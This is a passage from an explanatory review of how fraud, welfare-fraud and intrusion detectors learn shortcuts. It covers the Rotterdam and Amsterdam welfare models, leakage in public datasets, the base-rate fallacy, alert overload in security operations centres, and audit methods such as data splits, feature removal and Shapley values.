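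Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured part of this effect on real card payments. They trained one classifier on investigators' verdicts and another on the later labels for all payments. The one trained on verdicts put more frauds among its top alerts but had by far the worst AUC of the classifiers compared, because it ranked the less suspicious payments poorly. Averaging the two classifiers produced more precise alerts than training one classifier on both kinds of label, so investigators' verdicts are valuable as long as they are not the only source of labels.

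The researchers also tried a standard correction that gives more weight to the kinds of payment investigators rarely see, but it made the alerts less precise. Investigators see a payment because it looks fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the cases that most resembled fraud. The correction did work when the researchers drew the labelled cases at random from payments above 500 euros.

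They then joined payments from two non-consecutive months to create a sudden change. The share of compromised cards among the 100 checked fell by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on late labels and by 7.7% for the averaged one, so fresh verdicts helped the system adapt. The experiment shows that old patterns lose value, but the researchers did not trace either loss to particular features, so it does not show that the classifiers relied on shortcuts.

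An anomaly detector trained on payments presumed to be genuine avoids the bias in confirmed frauds, but its training data still includes any frauds that cardholders overlook.

### What public datasets can reveal

Researchers outside banks mostly have to use a few public datasets, and shortcuts are almost impossible to recognise in the best-known one. It is an anonymised part of the data Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, and contains 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect privacy, its creators replaced most original fields with 28 principal components, each a weighted sum of the originals. A researcher can find that a model depends on component V14, for example, but not whether V14 reflects the merchant, the country or the amount. Two days of data also can't show whether a pattern lasts.

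Many results on this dataset have a more basic fault. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, examined 20 published methods and found that many appeared to balance the data before dividing it into training and test sets. The usual tool, SMOTE, creates an artificial fraud at a random point between two similar real ones:

x_new = xᵢ + δ(xₖ − xᵢ), with δ between 0 and 1.

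If researchers create artificial frauds before splitting the data into training and test sets, an artificial fraud in the test set can lie between two frauds in the training set. If they also create enough to make the classes equal, more than 99.8% of the frauds are artificial. Hayat and Magnier deliberately repeated this mistake with a simple neural network and got a recall of 99.9%, which beat many of the sophisticated methods. This leakage of test information into the training data can inflate results even if every feature is relevant.

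Leakage does not always have such a large effect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that training models on data from the test period raised AUC by an average of 0.023 in datasets that changed over time, and hardly at all in others. The study covered many fields, so the effect on fraud data may differ.

Simulated data have readable fields, but the simulator can introduce patterns that reveal which transactions are fraudulent. The simulated PaySim dataset contains 6.36 million mobile-money transactions, of which 8,213 are frauds. Sharma found that the recorded change in the sender's balance matched the transaction amount to within one currency unit in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of genuine transactions. Removing the sender's balances lowered a classifier's average precision from 0.998 to 0.768. Removing only the difference between the balance change and the amount was not enough,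 because the classifier could reconstruct it from the balances and the amount.

The matching balances can't explain the near-perfect score by themselves. About 1.35 million genuine transactions also match, so flagging every match would give a precision of only 0.6%. The same fields also show whether the amount equals the sender's previous balance. According to *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023), a model that flags every such transaction as fraud is exceptionally accurate on PaySim. A real thief may well empty an account, so Sharma's correction removed a plausible sign of fraud along with an artifact of the simulation.

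*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) still kept such fields, on the grounds that little information would remain without them. Sharma's result of 0.768 suggests that removing them leaves enough information for a harder but useful test, at least if the recipient's balances are kept.

The Bank Account Fraud suite allows a more direct test because its creators planted the biases themselves. For *Turning the Tables* (2022), Jesus, Pombal and colleagues trained a generative model on real applications to open accounts at a large bank, then used it to produce six datasets, each with a million artificial applications, 30 features and eight months of data. In one dataset, Variant V, two extra features help identify fraud in one age group for six months and then stop helping. Jesus and colleagues compare this to fraudsters learning to evade a detector. *Understanding Unfairness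 in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), a study of over 500,000 real account applications, also predicts that fraud will shift as fraudsters learn to fool the live model.

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of a decision-tree classifier on the first six months of each dataset and tested them on the last two. Recall was much lower on Variant V, where the planted columns stopped being useful, than on a dataset where they kept working. The versions that did best on the unaltered dataset did not always do best on Variant V, so a bank that chose a model using stable data could end up with one that does poorly when a feature stops being useful. Because the planted columns are artificial, the result doesn't show how often real features lose their value this way.

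### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The best-documented public systems belonged to two Dutch cities. Both were supervised risk scores trained on past investigations, not anomaly detectors.

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues (2023) describe how they examined it for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published the findings with WIRED. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments. The city referred people in the top 10% for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average.

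Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If "accurate" means the share of investigations that found a violation, the model's share would have been about 32%, so roughly two out of three people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

The training data came from random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. This mix could easily create shortcuts. If tips uncovered fraud more often than other methods and more of them concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud.

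Age is the most worrying candidate. It was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Even if the city had chosen those 52 at random, a fraud rate measured on so few people could be wrong by about 14 percentage points either way. Another candidate is a language code of 0. Many recipients had it, and it appeared unusually often among the high scores. Rotterdam admitted it didn't know what the code meant.

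The journalists tested what the model relied on by copying the data, changing one characteristic for everyone and recomputing the scores. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people when everyone had poor Dutch instead of good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely when everyone was female instead of male. Both characteristics therefore affected the score. Showing that they were shortcuts would require comparing error rates between groups, and the city did not release the fraud labels needed to do that.

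Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The city now considers the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it notes that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It also defended the purpose of the checks, saying that finding a mistake early spares the recipient a larger repayment later. A WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that outside auditors had warned of possible bias and found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

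### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications using 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors.

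The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). The city reweighted the training cases to counteract this, and the gap nearly vanished when it tested the new version on past applications.

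The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

A badly chosen threshold probably explains the extra flags. Over 50% of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation when half of all applications did, it would mean only about a 9% chance when 7% did. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold could have fixed this part of the problem.

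The reversed bias is harder to explain. The model may have relied on patterns that held in past investigations but not among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance could easily produce that gap. The correction worked on old data and failed in use, but the case doesn't show that a shortcut caused the failure.

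Amsterdam's project manager said the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, but he wanted another year to improve it. The responsible city official stopped the project in November 2023 because he would have found it hard to defend. The city estimated the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, stresses that the model only gave advice and that several employees reviewed a flagged case before anyone decided on the benefit. Bias remained after the pilot ended, since the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

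### Who pays for the mistakes?

When a detector misses a fraud, the bank or its customer loses money, and the losses can continue until someone notices. In account-opening fraud, the thief quickly uses up the new account's credit, and the bank bears the whole cost because it can't trace the person behind the false identity.

A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time and may lose the bank a customer. Sharma cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. The person flagged may lose access to an account or a benefit. In Rotterdam, some investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayments.

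Even an ordinary threshold can reject far more honest applicants than fraudulent ones. Jesus and colleagues set theirs to allow a false positive rate of 5%, as banks often demand. Among 100,000 applications with 1,100 frauds, that means rejecting 4,945 honest applicants. If the model catches half of the frauds, it rejects about nine honest applicants for each fraud it catches.

In the unaltered dataset, the most accurate models were more than three times as likely to wrongly flag applicants over 50 as younger ones. Fraud was about twice as common in the older group, perhaps because thieves prefer to impersonate people to whom banks offer more credit. Age may then be a useful predictor of fraud, but honest older applicants are wrongly flagged more often because of whom thieves choose to impersonate. If thieves later choose other victims, the model will keep wrongly flagging older applicants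 more often, and will catch fewer thieves, until the bank retrains it.

### Why banks rarely publish such failures

There seems to be no published case of a bank tracing its losses to a shortcut. A disputed payment shows that the model missed a fraud, but not why, so the bank would first have to investigate what the model relied on. It would have little reason to publish the answer, which could embarrass the bank and show thieves what to change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not print any of their partner's real blocking rules because the rules were confidential.

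Public bodies are also reluctant to disclose their systems, although freedom-of-information laws give journalists some access. Braun and colleagues contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over both its model and its code. They received the training data by accident, hidden in a file of charts. Feathers (2023) observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. The lack of published bank cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

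## Why do these failures go unnoticed?

A bank or other operator may not notice that its detector relies on a shortcut. The test data often contain the same shortcut, so the detector can still test well, and the frauds or attacks it later misses raise no alerts.

### Tests that contain the same shortcut

Researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. A model that relies on a shortcut can pass this test because both parts contain the shortcut, as with the staged network attacks.

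In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested two published methods for identifying who wrote a computer program. The data came from a contest in which 204 programmers solved the same eight problems. Most of them copied their own template into every solution, including code they never used. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files only, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6 or 7% below its original level. The methods could recognise programming style, but they had relied heavily on the templates, which had raised their accuracy on the original test.

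This was one of several experiments that Arp and colleagues used to illustrate ten common pitfalls in security research.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the cases the model will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as later records |
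| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody tries a simpler method, such as the packet count that beat Kitsune |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures hide errors that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret the figures |
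| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the model under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attackers who target the model itself |

The researchers looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, published over about ten years. Two reviewers read each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found.

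These figures don't mean that 90% of the results were wrong. Some sampling bias is unavoidable, and Arp and colleagues chose the papers as typical examples, not at random. They contacted 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and all 49 who replied agreed that at least one pitfall might affect their own work.

Spurious correlations were clearly present in only 20% of the papers, but this is probably an underestimate. In other papers the reviewers couldn't tell, because no one had tried to explain the models' decisions.

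### Accuracy hides missed malware

Arp and colleagues also showed how a popular measure can hide the effect of a shortcut. They used a public archive of Android apps from Google Play, several Chinese stores and other sources. About 80% of the apps came from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners came from Chinese stores. Anyone who samples the archive without noticing this will get most of their harmless apps from Google Play and most of their malicious ones from Chinese stores.

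The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained and tested a supervised classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play | Relative change |
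|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | −12.2% |
| Drebin | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | −1.4% |
| Opseqs | Recall | 88.3% | 73.4% | −16.9% |
| Opseqs | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% | −2.5% |

The classifier using the Drebin features missed 15.4% of malware, up from 3.6%. Its accuracy barely changed because ten out of every eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise apps from the Google Play store.

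Recall may also have dropped partly because malware on Google Play has already got past Google's checks and is therefore harder for any classifier to detect. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same mix of sources, so the experiment doesn't show how a classifier trained on Chinese malware would do on malware from Google Play. It could do considerably worse.

### Have researchers stopped making these mistakes?

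*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a later review by a team that included three of the same researchers, suggests that these problems persist. It checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models in security for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present, compared with 22% in the earlier review. The two reviews used different lists of pitfalls, so the lower figure doesn't show that research has got worse.

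Roy and Minu cite a review of 91 studies on intrusion detection for internet-connected devices. The review attributed near-perfect accuracy to imbalanced data and biased evaluation, but this was a qualitative judgement rather than a measurement.

Repeating a published experiment would not reveal a shortcut either, since the same code and data should give the same score. Such checks also take a lot of work. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), one team spent more than eight person-years checking the code behind nearly 750 papers on AI in security.

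### The base-rate fallacy

Even a detector's fair test result is easy to misread when attacks are rare. Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Only about 1% of those who test positive are ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

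Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to a hypothetical small computer network. The network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate π is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%. If r is the detector's recall and f its false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

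With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%, about 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the share to about 2%, even with perfect recall. An operator who wants trustworthy alarms therefore gains much more from reducing false positives than from catching more intrusions.

The theorem also gives the probability that a record is harmless when the detector does not flag it:

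(1 − π)(1 − f) / ((1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − r)).

A detector that raises few alarms looks trustworthy even if it catches nothing, because intrusions are rare. Axelsson points out that an unflagged record is almost certain to be harmless whatever the detector's recall, and calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. With his numbers, the probability that it is harmless is 100% for a perfect detector and 99.998% for one that never flags anything. An operator checking random records from the second detector would have to read about 50,000, on average, to find one that belonged to an intrusion.

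### Better figures, more missed frauds

A detector can also get worse while the figures on its operator's screen improve. Suppose a bank's detector scores a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. A software update then lowers all the scores, but the threshold stays the same. Recall falls to 74% and the false positive rate to 0.35%. The recall figures match those in the image-resizing experiment, and the others are invented.

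| | Before | After | Visible from the alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,955 | 4,237 | Yes |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 3,497 | Yes |
| Frauds caught | 960 | 740 | Yes |
| Precision | 16.1% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 260 | No |

The detector misses more than six times as many frauds, but investigators have 29% fewer alerts to check, and a slightly larger share of them are real. The usual summary measures can still mislead someone who knows about every missed fraud, because accuracy rises from 99.50% to 99.62% and the F1 score from 0.276 to 0.283.

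Precision rises because false alarms fall by 30% and detected frauds by only 23%. Precision doesn't always rise when scores fall. If recall had dropped below about 67%, precision would have fallen too, and the bank would have had some warning.

The only bad sign in the alerts is that confirmed frauds fall from 960 to 740. But the bank would see the same 740 if thieves had attempted only 771 frauds and the detector had still caught 96% of them, missing 31 instead of 260. The bank can't tell these cases apart until cardholders dispute the fraudulent payments that the detector missed, which can take weeks.

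A company that monitors its own network has no equivalent of the disputed payment, although its staff do report problems. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch networks for attacks. Of the respondents who listed what usually triggers a response, 86% included endpoint alerts, which come from software on individual computers, 77% included user reports, and 63% included evidence from staff who actively searched for intruders. Some missed attacks are therefore found without an alert, but an intruder who copies files without disrupting anything gives users little to report.

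Many SOCs also judge themselves by the number of incidents they handle, which doesn't include the attacks they miss. In Crowley's survey, 70% of respondents reported this number, though only about 150 of the 444 respondents answered the survey's questions about such measures. It has been the most common measure for ten years and is the main one used to set budgets. Crowley objects that it shows how busy a team is, not whether it caught the right threats. A team whose detector began to miss attacks would handle fewer incidents, and its managers might conclude that it needed less money.

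### Too many alarms

Staff who might notice a fall in alerts often have good reason to welcome it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that at ten minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. The researchers found that most false alarms were "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. One company sold a piece of furniture whose name was also a database command. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't switch off the rule because real attacks use the same command.

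In the same survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and only two disagreed. When asked whether the tools often failed to detect attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The sample is tiny, but these answers are what one would expect from people who have to deal with every false alarm and rarely learn of a missed attack.

Too many false alarms can also make people ignore a real one. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new malware detector raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also switched off the detector's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the alarm, and say that many security operations centers avoid automatic responses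 because false alarms could disrupt the business.

Poor communication adds to analysts' work. One analyst described a sudden flood of unusual network traffic that puzzled both the security and networking teams. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling them. The analysts noticed this change because it increased traffic. An unannounced change that lowered a detector's scores would not have produced a flood of alerts to investigate.

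The evidence on alarm overload is mixed. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. Their own participants came mostly from SOCs in the security industry, many of them in Britain, and the studies provide little evidence about fraud investigators.

More recent interviews show that practitioners also worry about misses. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used large language models, and some of their SOCs already used them to handle alerts. The participants feared that analysts would rely too heavily on the models and overlook real attacks. If a model wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody sees the attack, even though the original detector caught it. One manager's model made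 the opposite error, repeatedly flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because it had no information that they were scheduled.

### Scores without reasons

An investigator can't spot a shortcut in a detector that gives only a score or a vague description. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that commercial tools often describe an alarm in one general sentence, without revealing the logic behind it. Another said that without more detail, analysts could not confirm whether anything bad had happened. They could sometimes inspect the network packets, but not if the traffic was encrypted.

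Analysts can also reach the right verdict without understanding what happened. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts at a European SOC on six cases taken from its own alarms, covering more than 30,000 logged events. With their usual tools, the analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in their own words. They were right in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases well.

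This matters for shortcuts because operators often judge a detector by investigators' verdicts. If an analyst confirms an attack without finding out what caused the alarm, the alert counts as correct even if the detector reacted to something irrelevant. The study didn't test this directly, since it examined the causes of alarms, not how a model had computed its scores. It also covered only one SOC, and the researchers do not claim the results apply to others.

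### Thresholds that follow the workload

Operators can also hide a failure by adjusting the threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable. There is little published evidence of how often they do this. One manager interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described reviewing past alarms with customers to check that the alarms stayed within what the customers would tolerate. That tolerance is reasonable to consider, but it doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses.

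Adjusting the threshold to restore the usual number of alerts can help or hurt, depending on what has changed. In the bank example, lowering the threshold until investigators again had 5,955 alerts would have caught some of the 260 missed frauds. If the scores had risen instead, as they did with the darkened product photographs, raising the threshold to restore the workload could have hidden real frauds.

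Some systems have investigators check a fixed number of alerts. In the card-fraud experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators checked the 100 most suspicious cards each day. If all scores fall equally, the same cards stay at the top and still get checked. But if the ranking gets worse, the number of alerts doesn't change, and the only sign is that fewer of the 100 cards turn out to be compromised. That would also happen if fraud became less common.

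Not everyone is under pressure to reduce alarms. Some interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks said analysts passed doubtful alarms on to customers because they feared missing something, looking incompetent or incurring fines. Analysts may miss fewer attacks this way, but they still can't catch those the detector never flagged, and customers have more false alarms to check.

### Models that customers cannot inspect

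Many organisations buy their detectors, so they may not know what data the vendor used for training or which features affect the score. In Crowley's survey, 38% of respondents said their security operations centre mainly used vendors' AI or machine-learning products without customising them, while 31% customised existing tools and 20% built their own. A year earlier, the SANS Institute, the training organisation behind the survey, reported that 42% used such tools without any customisation.

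In 2026, 43% of the survey's respondents used AI or machine learning outside any defined procedure, while 36% had made it part of one. The survey counted many kinds of AI tool, not only anomaly detectors. Crowley warns that analysts often use these tools without consistent checks on the results. A customer who works this way may lack the information to find a shortcut and have no one responsible for looking. But using a product unchanged does not prove that the customer cannot examine it.

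The older complaints about closed products mostly concern technology other than machine learning. Only two of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey used machine-learning tools, and the interviews focused on systems that match traffic against known attack patterns. Some interviewees distrusted machine-learning products because they expected many false alarms, and one noted that no independent body certified that the models were sound. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, vendors had competed mainly on how few attacks their products missed. Customers can count a product's false alarms after a few weeks of use, but they can't easily check the vendor's claim about missed attacks.

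## Which audits before deployment would reveal a shortcut?

Several audits can reveal a shortcut before a detector is deployed, but each misses some kinds of shortcut. The easiest need only the developer's existing data, and the hardest needs labelled cases from the place where the detector will be used. A customer who can't look inside a vendor's detector can still run the audits that require only submitting cases and reading the scores. Most of the evidence on these audits comes from supervised classifiers of network traffic and images.

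### Compare with a trivial baseline

An auditor can start by checking whether a very simple method, like the packet count that beat Kitsune, does as well as the detector on the same test.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared a baseline with detectors that look for attacks inside a computer. These detectors learn the usual links between programs, files and network connections, and give unusual activity a high score. The baseline was an allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. On four sets of recordings from an exercise run by DARPA, the American military research agency, the allowlist matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures at a fixed threshold.

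An unfamiliar program is a reasonable warning sign, but relying on it would miss an attacker who takes over a familiar program. The result shows that these recordings can't demonstrate much benefit from using anything besides names, but it doesn't prove that the learned detectors relied on names. Guerra and colleagues' more complex model did clearly better than the other learned detectors on the set with the most detailed records.

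If the data have labels, an auditor can also rank the fields before training any model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, score each field X by its adjusted mutual information with the label Y:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]).

Here I(X; Y) is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, H is the uncertainty of each on its own, and E[I] is the value of I expected by chance. A useless field scores about 0, and a field that matches the label one to one scores 1. Across three tasks and 19 public datasets of encrypted traffic, addresses and ports were consistently among the top fields. A person still has to decide which of the top fields have no sensible link to the task.

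Ranking fields by how much information each shares with the label can miss a shortcut that combines fields, although Wang and colleagues argue that any shortcut should appear near the top because it must share information with the label. Suppose every attack in a recording pairs an even port number with a Linux time-to-live value or an odd port number with a Windows one, and harmless traffic has the opposite pairs. If all four pairs are equally common, each field scores zero by itself, but a small decision tree can separate attacks perfectly by using both.

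### Split the data along the right line

A shortcut that exists only in the training data does not help a detector on the test. Auditors can therefore keep all the cases from one period, site or recording session on the same side of the train-test split. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) shows that the right split depends on how the data was collected.

They trained the same model to recognise types of internet service, such as video calls or games, in two collections of encrypted traffic. One has 75 recordings from a 5G network, each of a single app. The other has four weeks of traffic from many users on a national research network. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the types of service.

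| Division into training and test data | 5G recordings | National network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| By recording (5G) or day (national network) | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| By server | 0.637 | 0.588 |

On the national network, dividing the data by time or by user made no difference, and only new servers were a problem. On the 5G recordings, a split by time was especially hard. An older classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.255 when it was trained on the earliest traffic and tested on the latest. Those recordings span five months, so the apps and network conditions had probably changed.

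Sharma and colleagues propose a quick way to choose the split. The auditor trains a small decision tree on a single identifier, such as the server's address, and tests it under each possible split. With a random split of the 5G data, trees scored 0.999 using only the server address and 0.983 using only the recording's identity. The auditor should choose a split under which such trees do little better than always guessing the most common class.

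The drop from 0.992 to 0.567 overstates the effect of the shortcut. Some apps had only one or two recordings, so holding out a recording could remove a whole app from the training data. In one split, the model was trained on the virtual-world app Zepeto and then tested on whether it classified Roblox as the same type of service.

The name of a split can also be misleading, so *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), another study of encrypted traffic, covers splits by packet, sender and connection and counts the addresses and connections that the two sides still share. But no split exposes a shortcut that holds in every available session. In Roy and Minu's experiments, timestamps still helped classifiers even though no recording was on both sides.

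If an anomaly detector is tested on harmless cases from the same site as its training data and on attacks from another site, it can pass by reacting to the unfamiliar site rather than to the attacks. The test should also include harmless cases from the second site.

### Remove a suspect feature and retrain

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, audited a supervised classifier that recognises traffic from botnets, networks of infected computers. The classifier relied heavily on each connection's start time and source port. A start time never recurs. Operating systems usually assign source ports arbitrarily, but the infected machines in this dataset had used only a few ports.

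The researchers removed both features and retrained the classifier. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on malicious and harmless traffic, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement, because the higher figure depended on features that would not work elsewhere.

Removing any useful feature can lower accuracy, so a drop does not prove that the feature was a shortcut. If accuracy stays stable, the feature may still have been harmful, because the retrained model may be using a substitute, as nPrintML did after the time-to-live field was removed.

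Partial substitution may explain some results from *Bias in the Shadows*. Blanking addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both a large neural network and a decision tree on all six datasets tested. The loss was over 10 percentage points on a task of telling ransomware families apart, and 0.8 to 5.4 points on the other five datasets. In Wang and colleagues' figures, blanking server names raised the neural network's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they write that removing the names consistently lowered accuracy.

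Retraining shows what information the data contain, but not what the original model relied on. A customer who has only the finished product cannot retrain the model.

### Alter a feature that should not matter

An auditor can test the finished model by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the score moves. The botnet classifier gave one harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious. When Nadeem and colleagues moved the connection's start time four weeks earlier and changed nothing else, the classifier rated it 94% likely to be harmless. This single example proves that the score can depend on start time, but not how often it does.

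Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of test into a measure, the spurious score, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that a classifier does not assign to a certain class, add the suspected shortcut to each, and measure the share that the classifier now assigns to that class. They treat the classifier as relying on the shortcut if the share is above 85%, and as free of it if the share is below 10%. A bank could do the same with its detector by setting the seconds of many payments' timestamps to zero and counting how many then cross the threshold. This needs no fraud labels or access to the detector's internals.

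However, the auditor has to think of the right feature, and the altered case has to remain realistic. A method tested on image anomaly detectors avoids the first problem by searching for the alteration. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to edit an anomalous image as little as possible until the detector's score is close to zero. The network produces several versions of each image, each with different changes.

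In one test, the normal images were red digits and the digit one in any colour. The network turned anomalies into ones or coloured them red, so the detector was reacting to both shape and colour. A conventional heatmap highlighted only the strokes that differed from a one, because a heatmap shows where an anomaly is, not which property makes it anomalous.

In another test, with ships as the normal class, two of the three detectors accepted images with a changed background, though the object often looked much the same. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that these two detectors mainly use the background. The evidence for one of them is weak. By a standard measure of realism, its edited images on this photo collection were on average about three times as far from real normal images as the anomalies were, so the network that edited them may have found unnatural images that fool the detector.

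### What attribution methods compute

Attributions take more expertise to read, but they can suggest which features to alter or remove. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the Clever Hans score, works backwards through a neural network. If a unit j has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it gets a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its activation aᵢ times the weight wᵢⱼ of the connection:

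Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 10 and received contributions of 3 and 2, it passes back 6 and 4. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the resulting heatmaps showed that a classifier of smiling faces relied on a watermark, although the mouth also contributed in at least one picture.

Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. They work for any model, because they use only its output. The value of feature i is the average change in the score when the model learns that feature, over all orders in which it could learn the n features:

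φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. Suppose a payment detector's average score is 10. For one payment, the expected score is 30 if only the amount is known, 20 if only the hour is known, and 60 if both are known. The amount adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 30. The hour adds 10 when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50, which is the payment's score of 60 minus the average of 10.

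A large importance value for the wrong feature would suggest a shortcut, but explanation methods often differ on which features have large values. Nadeem and colleagues compared SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's scores on slightly altered copies of a case. Across 140 connections, the two methods differed on 25.5% of the three most important features.

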